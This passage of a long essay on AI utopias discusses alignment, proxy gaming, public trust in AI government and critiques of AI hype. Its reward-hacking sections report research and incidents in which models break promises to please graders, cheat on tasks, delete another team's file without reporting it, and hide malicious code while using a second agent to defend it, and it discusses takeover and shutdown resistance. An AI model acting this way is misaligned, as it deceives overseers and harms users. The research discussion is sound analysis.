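These reasons can be outweighed. Bostrom notes that expansion may not be worthwhile for a system that lacks the technology or faces equally powerful rivals. The argument also applies much better to a system that plans over weeks, like the workers in Amodei's "country of geniuses", than to one that answers a question and stops. But it implies that good behaviour in tests of a weak system is limited evidence of how the system would behave with much more power. If it had the wrong goal, cooperating might be the best way to reach that goal while people could still switch it off, and it might stop cooperating once they could not.

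### Saying what people want

If intelligence does not give an AI a good aim, somebody has to specify one. Yudkowsky, who once thought a powerful enough machine would need no such help, gives examples of how specifying an aim could go wrong. An AI trained to make people smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. One trained with a reward button might devote itself to storing ever larger totals of reward.

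He does not think a list of moral rules would solve the problem. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and a programmer who wrote down ten would leave out all the others. If liberty was left out, the machine might sacrifice it to keep us safe.

Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should instead work out what people would want under better conditions. His first example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. Handing him box A would grant his request but not his wish, since he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

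Coherent extrapolated volition extends this idea to all of humanity. Yudkowsky defines it, in part, as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we would like to be. The AI would also have to model how people would influence one another as they matured together. It would act only where the resulting wishes agreed, and it would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would ask a programmer or shut down safely. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting point. The AI could find out what system people would prefer to live under and replace itself with that system.

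The main objection is that there may be no single answer for the AI to find. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to settle an abstract question about patterns on a grid. With the scientist's education, the hunter might come to want what the scientist wants, but it is not clear that this would still be his own wish. Other ways of making him wiser might produce other wishes, so somebody has to choose a method before the AI can begin.

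Yudkowsky saw much of this problem himself. He wrote that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final answers, which would give the programmers great influence however hard they tried to avoid it. He added that he might abandon the whole idea within a year.

The objection matters most where people want different things. Nearly everyone who has to pay bribes would like to stop, so an AI could probably find agreement on that. Agreement on how to divide wealth would be much harder to find.

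### A machine told to reduce recorded corruption

Even an aim that most people share is hard to turn into an instruction. Suppose a government puts an AI system in charge of its anti-corruption agency and tells it to minimise the number of corruption cases recorded each year. Officials take 10,000 bribes a year, people complain about 20% of them, and the agency's rules count half of those complaints as corruption. The agency therefore records 1,000 cases. The system could halve that number in several ways:

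| What the system does | Bribes paid | Share reported | Share of reports counted | Cases recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10,000 | 20% | 50% | 1,000 |
| Catches and deters bribery | 5,000 | 20% | 50% | 500 |
| Makes complaining harder | 10,000 | 10% | 50% | 500 |
| Narrows the definition of corruption | 10,000 | 20% | 25% | 500 |

Only the system that deters bribery has reduced corruption. Engineers can't tell this from the score, because it is the product of three numbers and many combinations give the same product. If they train a system to lower the score, they reward all three methods equally.

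In practice, a score based on recorded complaints may reward the honest method least. When an agency starts catching corrupt officials, more people may think it worthwhile to complain. If bribes fell by a quarter while the share reported doubled, recorded cases would rise by 50%, so the score would get worse even though corruption had fallen. A longer complaints form would improve the score by the end of the year because it would discourage people from reporting.

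This is proxy gaming, which means raising the measured score for a goal without achieving the goal. It requires no malice and no superintelligence. (Officials who wanted a flattering figure could also order the system to do it.)

The government could add an anonymous survey asking people whether they have paid a bribe. This would expose both tricks in the table, as long as the system had no influence over the survey. But a system that ran much of the government might be able to affect who answered, what the questions covered or whether people felt safe telling the truth. Keeping any measure independent of the system gets harder as the government delegates more power to it.

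### Trained systems that play to their graders

AI developers already face this problem. In reinforcement learning, a grader, which may be a program or another AI model, scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The US standards agency NIST warns that developers must design these tasks carefully, or models will settle on unintended solutions that score well. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent, and notes that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at detecting it.

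A model might learn a few tricks for particular tasks, or it might learn a general habit of seeking high scores from whatever grades it. The two are hard to distinguish because a model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does what its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards the right thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, found a way to separate them, using versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different stages of its training.

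They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then received a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. Since the copies differed only in their documents, a difference in behaviour would show how much the grader's supposed preferences mattered.

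A version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. Before the researchers gave it any documents, the late version had also broken its promise close to 87% of the time.

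Each rate comes from about 300 trials, so a change this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The team found a similar upward trend across 14 coding tests, although its strength varied. In a separate experiment with another OpenAI model, a version trained to cheat on tests was much more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences, with the average shift rising from 33 to 86 points.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, so we cannot infer from the results how often OpenAI's public release would break a promise. But the results do show that training for ability alone can strengthen a model's tendency to please a grader. In the corruption example, a system with this tendency would lower the score by whatever method it had learned the grader accepts.

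In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers models that people can use now. It gives AI agents ordinary tasks and measures the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. At the other extreme, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. One agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

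The range is so wide that generalizing about whether "AI cheats" is of little use. Smaller differences deserve less weight. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, though Faisal reports that it pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

Whether an AI agent cheats also depends on its situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. A government that used thousands of cooperating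 agents could not safely assume that each would behave as it had when tested alone.

None of these experiments involved a superintelligence, and they used tasks on which people could recognise cheating. A far more capable system might cheat undetected, so its measured rate of cheating could be close to zero even if it was dishonest. A high rate also does not show that a model would seize power if it could, since deleting another team's file may reflect carelessness more than ambition. Finally, the rate does not measure how much harm each instance does. The British government's AI Security Institute warns that more capable models could do more damage even if they cheated no more often, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

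### Christiano's warning and the optimists' reply

Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *Sock puppets*). He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth. People would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person would be to stop the US military, according to Wells (2026, *Driverless*).

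Christiano's reasoning parallels the corruption example. Training rewards models for high scores, which is different from giving them the goal of helping, and models are learning to game the grading. He described a test in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public software site. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done and used a second agent, posing as a user, to argue that the code was acceptable.

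In an interview a few days later, speaking as a private citizen, he said the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and put the chance of superintelligence in that time at perhaps one in three if development did not slow (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply a risk of about 30% in the cases where it arrives within the year. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he put the three-year risk near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps. These are one expert's judgements about an event with no precedent, and there is no record of similar forecasts to check them against.

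Optimists reply that current models largely follow instructions, and that alignment improves with use because companies find and correct the failures. Gray Swan's results give them some support, since companies can evidently reduce the kind of cheating its tests detect. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 14.1% for the earlier Opus 5.

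Reports from ordinary users also suggest that most failures so far have been small. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier rated about 79% of them negligible or minor and 121 severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and the collection leaves out the times when agents did as they were told, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

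Christiano accepts part of the optimists' case. He expects better graders and fixes for known cheats to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will help find a solution in time. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, also treats alignment as a problem that may have a technical solution.

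Learning from use works best when users can see that something has gone wrong. A programmer whose agent deletes a file will usually notice and complain, and the developer can change the training. In the anti-corruption agency, the people best placed to notice the failure would be those who had paid bribes and given up complaining.

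## The case that AI utopias are promotion or a substitute for religion

Company leaders and alignment researchers disagree about how hard it will be to get a good outcome, but most of them expect AI to become powerful enough to produce one. Other critics ask where that expectation comes from and how it affects the people who hold it. Some sociologists think it spreads because it raises money. Several scholars of religion have noticed that it closely resembles Christian hopes of salvation. The philosopher Karl Popper, writing before AI existed, thought that aiming at a perfect society was dangerous even when done with good motives. These criticisms don't depend on one another.

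### How a promise raises money

In ordinary speech, someone who makes a promise takes on an obligation to keep it. Sociologists of technology also use the word for any talk that makes a technology look promising. *Promises, promises, promises* (Nerlich, 2017) describes an argument that began with this difference. The researcher David Keith had written that cooling the planet artificially would be cheap and technically easy. A critic called that a promise, and Keith wasn't sure what he had promised. Most forecasts about AI and disease are promises in the sociologists' sense, although Amodei accepted the ordinary sense when he conceded that AI companies had not yet delivered on their promises.

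The sociology of expectations studies the effects such talk has before anyone knows whether it is true. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe this as looking at the future rather than into it. For example, a forecast made in 2026 about medicine in 2035 may persuade somebody to pay for a laboratory. The field's best-known statement is an editorial by Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, summarizes their argument that promising a technology attracts the investment, talent and legitimacy that make the promise more likely to come true.

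Suppose a company announces that AI will end most disease within ten years. Investors who believe it, or who think other investors will, put in money, which the company spends on data centres and researchers. Lenders then want interest, shareholders want growth, and a government that relaxed its planning rules wants jobs, so the company must now deliver what was only a possibility. Van Lente's central claim in *Promising technology* (1993) is that promises become requirements in this way. He illustrates the pull of technological promise with the worldwide race to build high-definition television.

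If returns come late, a company needs more money, and a new promise helps to raise it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) describes this risk for AI. Expected productivity gains support share prices and construction, the resulting debts depend on returns that may be slow or uneven, and firms may automate more aggressively to justify what they have spent. The paper also allows for a better outcome, in which the gains occur, many people share in them and the investment pays for itself.

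The cycle can continue even after a promise fails. *Democracy versus innovation* (2019), a blog post from Delft University of Technology, points out that people who made a failed promise can blame too little money, too much legislation or a society that was not ready. Outsiders find these excuses hard to dismiss because they are sometimes correct.

Isomorphic Labs fits this pattern, since it raised its $5 billion after Hassabis had talked of ending disease and while its first drugs were still on their way to trials. But an honest company making steady progress on a product that takes years to develop would look the same. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether investors paid for the promise of ending disease or for the laboratory results.

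Past technologies give some reason for suspicion. Brown and Michael studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs in human patients, which promised a convenient supply of donor tissue. Its supporters had to address both the risk that animal tissue may be so different from ours that the body rejects it and the risk that it may be so similar that animal diseases cross over with it. The Expectations Network, which researchers founded in 2002, reports that early hype is often far out of proportion to what follows. Its examples include stem cells and nanotechnology. People study these partly because of the hype around them, so we can't use them to estimate how often big promises fail in general.

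An AI company that needs investors' money may still be able to deliver what it promises, and the sociologists' own theory implies that some promises come true because people funded them.

### Deep hype

Hype consists of public promises about a technology that go beyond the evidence and serve to attract money, attention or political support. It usually fades when a product goes on sale and disappoints people. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that a longer-lasting kind surrounds artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. This "deep hype" consists of promises that AGI will transform civilisation at some undefined time, which makes it "nearly impossible to verify in the present".

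Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine uncertainties that sustain the hype about AGI. Four concern the technology itself: what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. A vague definition lets very different investors see what they want in the same project. Belsunces Gonçalves cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft at one point defined AGI as a system that had earned at least $100 billion in profit. Vague dates also help, because AGI can seem close enough to justify spending now without anyone having to explain why it hasn't arrived.

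Investors have put large sums behind the idea. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, and in April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, then the largest single funding round for any private technology start-up. Belsunces Gonçalves attributes much of this to venture capital, which funds risky young companies in the hope of enormous returns and so rewards founders who overpromise.

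The theory of deep hype explains well how a promise can survive repeated missed dates. It is less convincing when it treats warnings of extinction as part of the same hype, on the grounds that they make the technology look powerful and its makers look like guardians. Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time*, which Belsunces Gonçalves cites, called for shutting AI development down, which seems unlikely to promote it. If hopes, fears, early dates and late dates all count as signs of deep hype, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against the theory.

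Many of the promises are also easier to check than the theory suggests. Reporters have already checked Amodei's forecast about AI writing software, and by the late 2030s anyone will be able to look up whether cancer has declined as far as he predicted.

### Words with two meanings

Some of the vagueness comes from the vocabulary. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) points out that many AI terms have a rich everyday meaning and a much narrower technical one. It calls exploiting this gap "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight". A speaker uses such a term, listeners take it in the everyday sense, and the speaker can retreat to the technical sense if anyone objects.

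One of their examples is "reasoning". A widely cited paper on chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, left open whether the model was really reasoning. The paper's title still says the technique "elicits reasoning". Another is "alignment". A company may say it has aligned a model when it means that the model scores well on tests of what raters prefer, and a listener may conclude that the model has good values.

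LaCroix and colleagues' criticism applies even to speakers who don't intend to deceive, as long as the misunderstanding is foreseeable and funders, journals and newspapers reward the exciting word. The habit of using such words dates from the start of the field, when John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 partly to attract money for a summer workshop. In the 1970s the AI researcher Drew McDermott urged colleagues to stop giving programs names like UNDERSTAND. He suggested using names like G0034 instead, then seeing whether anyone could be convinced that the programs understood anything.

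McDermott's advice is good, and it also shows the limits of the criticism. If G0034 finds a working antibiotic, patients will get better whatever its name is. Misleading words are a reason to ask what a system has done, and sometimes the answer is impressive. (How far such language changes public opinion is a separate question, which researchers have tried to measure.)

The word "solve" can cause the same confusion, because writing down a correct policy does not solve poverty the way proving a theorem solves a mathematical problem.

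### The reply from mathematics

Belsunces Gonçalves wrote in 2025 that AGI works as a fiction precisely because it is not technically feasible. Whether today's systems count as AGI depends on the definition, but AI has since done things that many people would have expected only from AGI. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

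The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but people didn't have to trust the company to accept the proof.

Other promises about AI's capabilities have also come at least partly true, as with AlphaFold and the AI-written code at Anthropic. Dismissing forecasts of very capable AI as sales talk now has a poor track record.

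This success is a poor guide to what AI could do in politics, which lacks almost everything that makes mathematics suitable for AI. Mathematicians had agreed since the nineteenth century on what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have to show, but people do not agree on what a fair share of wealth is. A model working on a proof can also make a million attempts and get a reliable check on each, without needing an experiment or anyone's permission, whereas a model designing a welfare system might have to wait years for results that economists would then dispute.

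People also resist policies in a way they don't resist theorems, because a policy can threaten someone's income, including a minister's. A proof remains valid once found, but a programme against poverty needs money every year from a legislature that can repeal it.

Medicine lies somewhere between the two. Searching for a molecule that blocks a virus is somewhat like searching for a proof, but testing the molecule on patients is not. The proof should therefore make us more confident that AI will supply difficult ideas, including some that cures depend on, but it is almost no evidence about whether officials will stop taking bribes.

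### Salvation, judgement and paradise

Amodei wrote in a 2024 essay that he disliked hearing AI leaders talk about their mission "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". Barkett, who compared that essay with Altman's *The Intelligence Age* from the same autumn, thinks both men reject the role of prophet and then prophesy anyway. In Barkett's view, they present AGI as the next stage of history, mention risks without letting them change the conclusion, and make the AI companies seem indispensable while hardly naming them.

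The description suits Altman, who gives the risks a couple of sentences in about a thousand words. It is less fair to Amodei. Barkett argues that Amodei's cautions do nothing to narrow his claims, but those claims become much weaker as he moves from medicine to government. Barkett also sets aside whether either man's predictions are accurate, which is what a patient would most want to know.

The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that since the Middle Ages many Western inventors hoped to recover the perfection that Adam lost, and that this hope persisted in spaceflight, genetic engineering and AI. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world with popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In both, the present world is badly flawed, a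 new one is coming soon, and the people who enter it will have better bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, this body could be a computer running a copy of the person's mind.

In AI utopias, salvation becomes escape from ageing and death, paradise becomes a world without scarcity, and judgement becomes the arrival of a superintelligence that will save or destroy us. Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, told the Danish futures magazine Farsight, in *Deus in Machina*, that people absorb such ideas from the surrounding culture, often without noticing. She thinks the main source is a Western Protestant picture of God as all-knowing, all-powerful and perhaps all-good. It is easy to see a machine that keeps getting more intelligent in the same way.

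Some people openly link AI with religion. The engineer Anthony Levandowski founded a church for AI called Way of the Future, and said in 2017 that a machine able to do everything a god can do would in effect be one. The pattern also appears outside Christianity. Singler mentions research by Geraci and a colleague among Hindus, some of whom think AI might play the part of Kalki, the incarnation of Vishnu expected to restore the world at the end of the present age.

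None of this shows that the hopes are false. The Gospels describe the blind receiving their sight, and surgeons now routinely restore it to people with cataracts. Singler takes no position on whether such beliefs are true. The pattern is also easy to find, since any campaign against a disease describes a bad present, a better future and the effort needed to get there.

A more damaging version of the criticism is that agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems if a set of beliefs has spread through their profession. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) applies this to Bostrom, who rejected Kurzweil's arguments about when superintelligence would come and relied on surveys of experts instead. The experts had probably absorbed some of the same ideas. People who consider AGI a silly topic are also unlikely to fill in a survey about when it will arrive, a problem that Bostrom and his co-author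 Vincent Müller acknowledged. These are good reasons to give such surveys less weight and to look at what AI systems can do in tests.

Calling the hope a *substitute* for religion also makes a claim about believers' minds. Comparing books can't establish that claim, but psychologists have run experiments on how people's thoughts about God affect their reliance on AI.

### Gebru, Torres and the eugenics charge

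The computer scientist Gebru and the philosopher Torres (2024) trace the dream of AGI to a more recent and uglier source. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, the first four look forward to improved humans, very long lives, runaway machine intelligence and expansion into space, while the other three focus on reasoning better, doing as much good as possible and giving great weight to people in the far future.

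Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much AGI research come from the eugenics movement of twentieth-century Britain and America, which wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children. One historical link is Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, says that racist and ableist attitudes remain widespread among people building AGI, who talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid being held accountable.

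Critics reply that this is the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by where it came from. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* compares the argument to calling someone a eugenicist because a great-great-grandfather was one. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether a label for such loosely connected beliefs is informative. Some people given the label want to build AGI as fast as possible, and others want to ban it. Torres answers that the two camps imagine more or less the same future. Even if they do, they would give opposite advice to a government deciding whether to license AI companies.

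The history gives us a reason to look for surviving bias. For example, many deaf people do not regard deafness as a disease, and they might reasonably ask who chose the conditions that AI is supposed to abolish. But finding such bias would take evidence about today's companies and their products, which the history cannot provide.

Gebru and Torres also recommend that researchers build systems for defined tasks, for which engineers can develop safety procedures, instead of one system meant to do everything. This recommendation does not depend on the history. AlphaFold is the kind of system they want. A general-purpose model produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so general systems can clearly produce important results. But the proof does not address their argument, which was mainly about safety.

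### Popper's objection to perfect ends

Popper would have objected to some AI utopias even if the technology worked and its makers were sincere. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he contrasted two ways of changing a society. A utopian engineer starts with a blueprint of the ideal state and works backwards to the steps needed to reach it. A piecemeal engineer picks a specific evil, tries a remedy and adjusts it according to the results.

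Popper thought that following a blueprint for an ideal society leads planners to use bad means. Science can't prove which ideal society is right, so planners committed to one will meet people who reasonably prefer another. Building it takes decades, and the planners have to keep going despite complaints from those who suffer along the way. This tempts them to treat criticism as an obstacle and then to silence it.

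The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar argument in a 2023 manifesto, which Belsunces Gonçalves quotes. Andreessen wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved was "a form of murder". About 60 million people die each year, or five million a month. Anyone certain that AI will soon prevent most of those deaths will find it hard to justify a month's delay for a safety test or a parliamentary debate. But the calculation depends on that certainty, and it can favor delay if haste makes a catastrophe more likely. Amodei has called for slowing down despite his hopes for medicine, so a grand goal does not always make people reckless.

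Popper also objects that planners who change everything at once cannot learn from the results. If a government replaced its judges, tax inspectors and permit clerks with AI in the same year and bribery then fell by half, nobody could tell which of the three changes had caused the drop, or whether one of them had made things worse. If the government started with the permit office in one city, it could compare that city with its neighbours.

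Popper's objection hardly applies to cures. He wanted governments to fight concrete evils such as disease and poverty, and medicine advances by testing one treatment at a time. His objection applies much more to the all-knowing "algocrat" that Lechterman imagines, and most of all to a superintelligence with reasons to prevent anyone from switching it off. A city that dislikes its automated permit office can go back to using clerks, but such a superintelligence might not let people replace it. Yudkowsky's 2004 design did provide for replacement and shutdown, but both safeguards would depend on the machine working as he intended.

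## Whether the hope rests on trust in AI or distrust of institutions

In one organisation's surveys, very few people say they want a machine to govern them, but many say they trust a chatbot more than the politicians who represent them. It is therefore unclear whether people who hope for honest government by AI trust AI or simply distrust existing institutions.

People who hope AI will end corruption, want and disease may trust AI itself. If so, the hope should be strongest among those who think most highly of the technology, whatever they think of their government. Or they may have given up on politicians, in which case it should be strongest among people whom politicians have let down, even if they know little about AI. Some psychologists suggest that feeling no control over one's life may also make people want to believe that something will eventually put the world in order.

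A person can have all of these reasons at once, but different events would change their mind about each. For example, a chatbot scandal might destroy someone's trust in AI without restoring any of their faith in parliament.

### Trusting a chatbot and wanting it to decide

The most quoted figure is that 58% of respondents trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. It comes from the *2025 Global Dialogues Index* of the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that collects public views on AI. CIP questioned more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds during 2025. Chatbots also ranked above civil servants, faith leaders and corporations, and below only family doctors and public research institutions.

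The 58% reflects opinions of politicians as much as opinions of chatbots. Someone who rates a chatbot four out of ten for trustworthiness and a member of parliament two out of ten belongs to the 58% without having much trust in AI. When CIP asked about chatbots on their own, 55% trusted them. Only about 34% trusted the companies that make them, which is odd, because a company can change how its chatbot behaves overnight. People may be judging chatbots by the help they have received with a letter or a rash. That experience is reasonable evidence of how well a chatbot handles such tasks, but weak evidence of how the same system would behave in a ministry.

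Other pollsters have found less trust. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported in August that people did not trust AI and trusted its makers even less. The two results and Anthropic's American survey agree about the companies.

CIP also asked whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their representatives. CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* puts the answers under a heading about trust, but the question is about ability. A voter could think a chatbot would write a better budget because it knows more economics, and still consider the finance minister honest. In the ninth round of the survey, which covered 1,103 people in 69 countries, 36.6% agreed that AI could decide better.

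Far fewer people wanted AI to decide for them than thought it could decide better. When CIP asked the same group how they would like their community to make its decisions, only 3.7%, or about 40 people, chose an AI deciding on their behalf. Even if all 40 thought AI could decide better, roughly nine in ten of the people who held that view did not choose this option.

Delegation means letting an AI system take a decision, as opposed to letting it advise the person who decides. Support in the ninth round fell steeply as the AI's role moved from advice towards delegation:

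| What the AI would do | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Help people understand the issues while they decide | 49.7% |
| Look for common ground whenever that might be useful | 38.0% |
| Apply existing rules quickly, in place of a longer meeting | 33.0% |
| Write a person's arguments | 30.6% |
| Represent a person's arguments | 26.6% |
| Find common ground that becomes the basis for new policy | 13.5% |
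| Attend a meeting in a person's place | 9.5% |
| Decide on people's behalf | 3.7% |

These figures come from several questions with different answer options, so small gaps between rows mean little. The gap between the top and bottom rows is too large for those differences to explain.

Most respondents did not want anyone, human or AI, to decide for them, so their answers don't show that they reject AI in particular as a ruler. Only 8.4% wanted a human to decide on their behalf, which is roughly what elected representatives do. Among the 12% or so who were willing to hand decisions over, about three in ten preferred an AI, close to the share who thought AI could decide better.

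The answers about criminal justice are stronger evidence that people oppose delegating decisions to AI. When CIP asked people to suppose that AI decided more accurately than humans, 70.6% still said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Better performance would not answer this objection. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed that humans should decide because they are the ones affected and the AI is "not affected at all".

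That reasoning disqualifies AI because it has no personal stake. It directly contradicts the case for an unbribable official, which treats the lack of a stake as the machine's main advantage.

Many of these people felt let down by politics. Nearly half (48.7%) said one of the main things keeping them from having a say was that their view would change nothing. Yet 77.2% said that a personal report from an AI, explaining how a local decision would affect their household, would make them likelier to join in making it. On the spending of local taxes, where officials have obvious chances to steal, 47.8% wanted help from an AI and 28.0% from a human. Their disappointment seems to have made them want to be better informed when they vote, rather than to have a new ruler.

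CIP recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Two-thirds of those in the ninth round were under 35, and the group was more urban and more used to digital technology than the world's population as a whole. The 2025 index calls its participants "a representative sample of the globe", but CIP more accurately says in its account of the ninth round that this is not a nationally representative poll. Young people who do paid work online probably trust chatbots more than older people do, so the 58% may well be too high for the general public. The low support for delegation is more convincing, because older people who rarely use AI are unlikely to be keener than this group to let it decide.

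### What Europeans have told pollsters since 2019

In January 2019, IE University in Spain polled 2,500 European adults about AI in government, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* One in four said they would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country. The share was one in three in the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom.

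Diego Rubio, who directed the university's research centre on technology and government, said that this attitude "probably relates to the growing mistrust" of governments and politicians. He was right to say "probably", because a national percentage cannot show whether the people who prefer AI are the ones who mistrust politicians. IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* also reports that 70% wanted politicians to take strong measures to limit automation. This complicates his explanation, since people who had entirely given up on politicians would be unlikely to ask them for such measures.

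Two years later the university announced that 51% of Europeans supported giving parliamentary seats to algorithms, the figure Lechterman cites. The question had changed, so support had not necessarily doubled. The 2021 survey asked about reducing the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to people's data, according to NBC Washington. This is a milder proposal, because the remaining members could outvote the AI.

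The comparison can be misleading, as British opinion shows. About a third of Britons preferred AI in 2019 and 31% supported it in 2021, according to IE University's *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*. British support had hardly changed, but Britain went from one of the keenest countries to well below the European average. Majorities in the Netherlands (56%) and Germany (54%) also opposed the idea, according to Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021). The survey covered 2,769 people in 11 countries, or about 250 in each, so the margin of error for a single country is about six percentage points. Sampling error could therefore explain the German majority but not the British one.

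In the 2021 survey, 75% of respondents in China supported replacing some members of parliament with AI, while 60% of Americans opposed it. If distrust of government were the main reason for wanting AI in power, we would expect roughly the opposite, because pollsters usually find much more trust in government in China than in the United States. However, Chinese respondents may be wary of criticising their government to a stranger.

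More recent surveys show the same preference for limited uses that CIP found. In 2024, 79% of Europeans supported using AI for public services such as traffic control, but most opposed letting it decide on parole, according to India Education Diary's *67% of Europeans fear AI manipulation in elections*. About a third of those aged 18 to 34 would trust an AI app to vote for them. This is far more than the 3.7% in CIP's survey, but an app that votes the way its owner would vote is more like an assistant than a ruler.

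In October 2025, IE University asked 3,010 adults in ten countries to choose between a flawless AI boss and a human boss who occasionally makes mistakes. *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) reports that 90.3% chose the human and 9.7% chose the AI. Like CIP's question about sentencing, this one assumed that the AI would perform better, and most people still rejected it. They may want a boss they can argue with, or one whose mistakes will sometimes be in their favour. They may also doubt that an AI could be flawless, even when told to assume it.

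The university writes new questions every year, so we cannot use these surveys to track whether Europeans are becoming more or less willing to be governed by AI. In the surveys, their willingness depends heavily on what the AI would be allowed to do.

### Whether distrust of government makes people want AI

To find out whether distrust leads to support for AI, researchers need to measure both in the same people. For *Support for AI in Public Administration*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) surveyed 987 people in the United Kingdom and 2,157 in Japan in November 2024. They asked how much each person supported using AI for simple, routine tasks in public administration, and then for complex ones, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). They also measured trust in government, fear of AI and belief in AI's benefits, each from 1 to 7.

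Average support in Britain was 2.72 for simple tasks and 2.23 for complex ones. In Japan it was 3.08 and 2.75. Only the Japanese score for simple tasks was above the middle of the scale, and only slightly.

People who trusted their government were more willing to let AI work in it. Among Britons of the same age, sex, education and political leaning, those with the highest possible trust in government scored about 0.8 points higher on support for AI doing simple tasks than those with the lowest. In Japan the difference was just under half a point. If contempt for officials drove the hope for AI, people with less trust should have been more supportive.

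Opinions of AI mattered more than trust in government. When the researchers took these opinions into account, the British difference linked to trust in government shrank to about 0.4 points, and for complex tasks it became too small to distinguish from zero. The difference between Britons who most and least believed that AI has beneficial uses was about 2.1 points, over half the length of the scale. This strongly supports the idea that the hope rests on trust in AI, but the size of the effect should be discounted somewhat, because believing that AI has good uses and supporting one particular use are nearly the same opinion.

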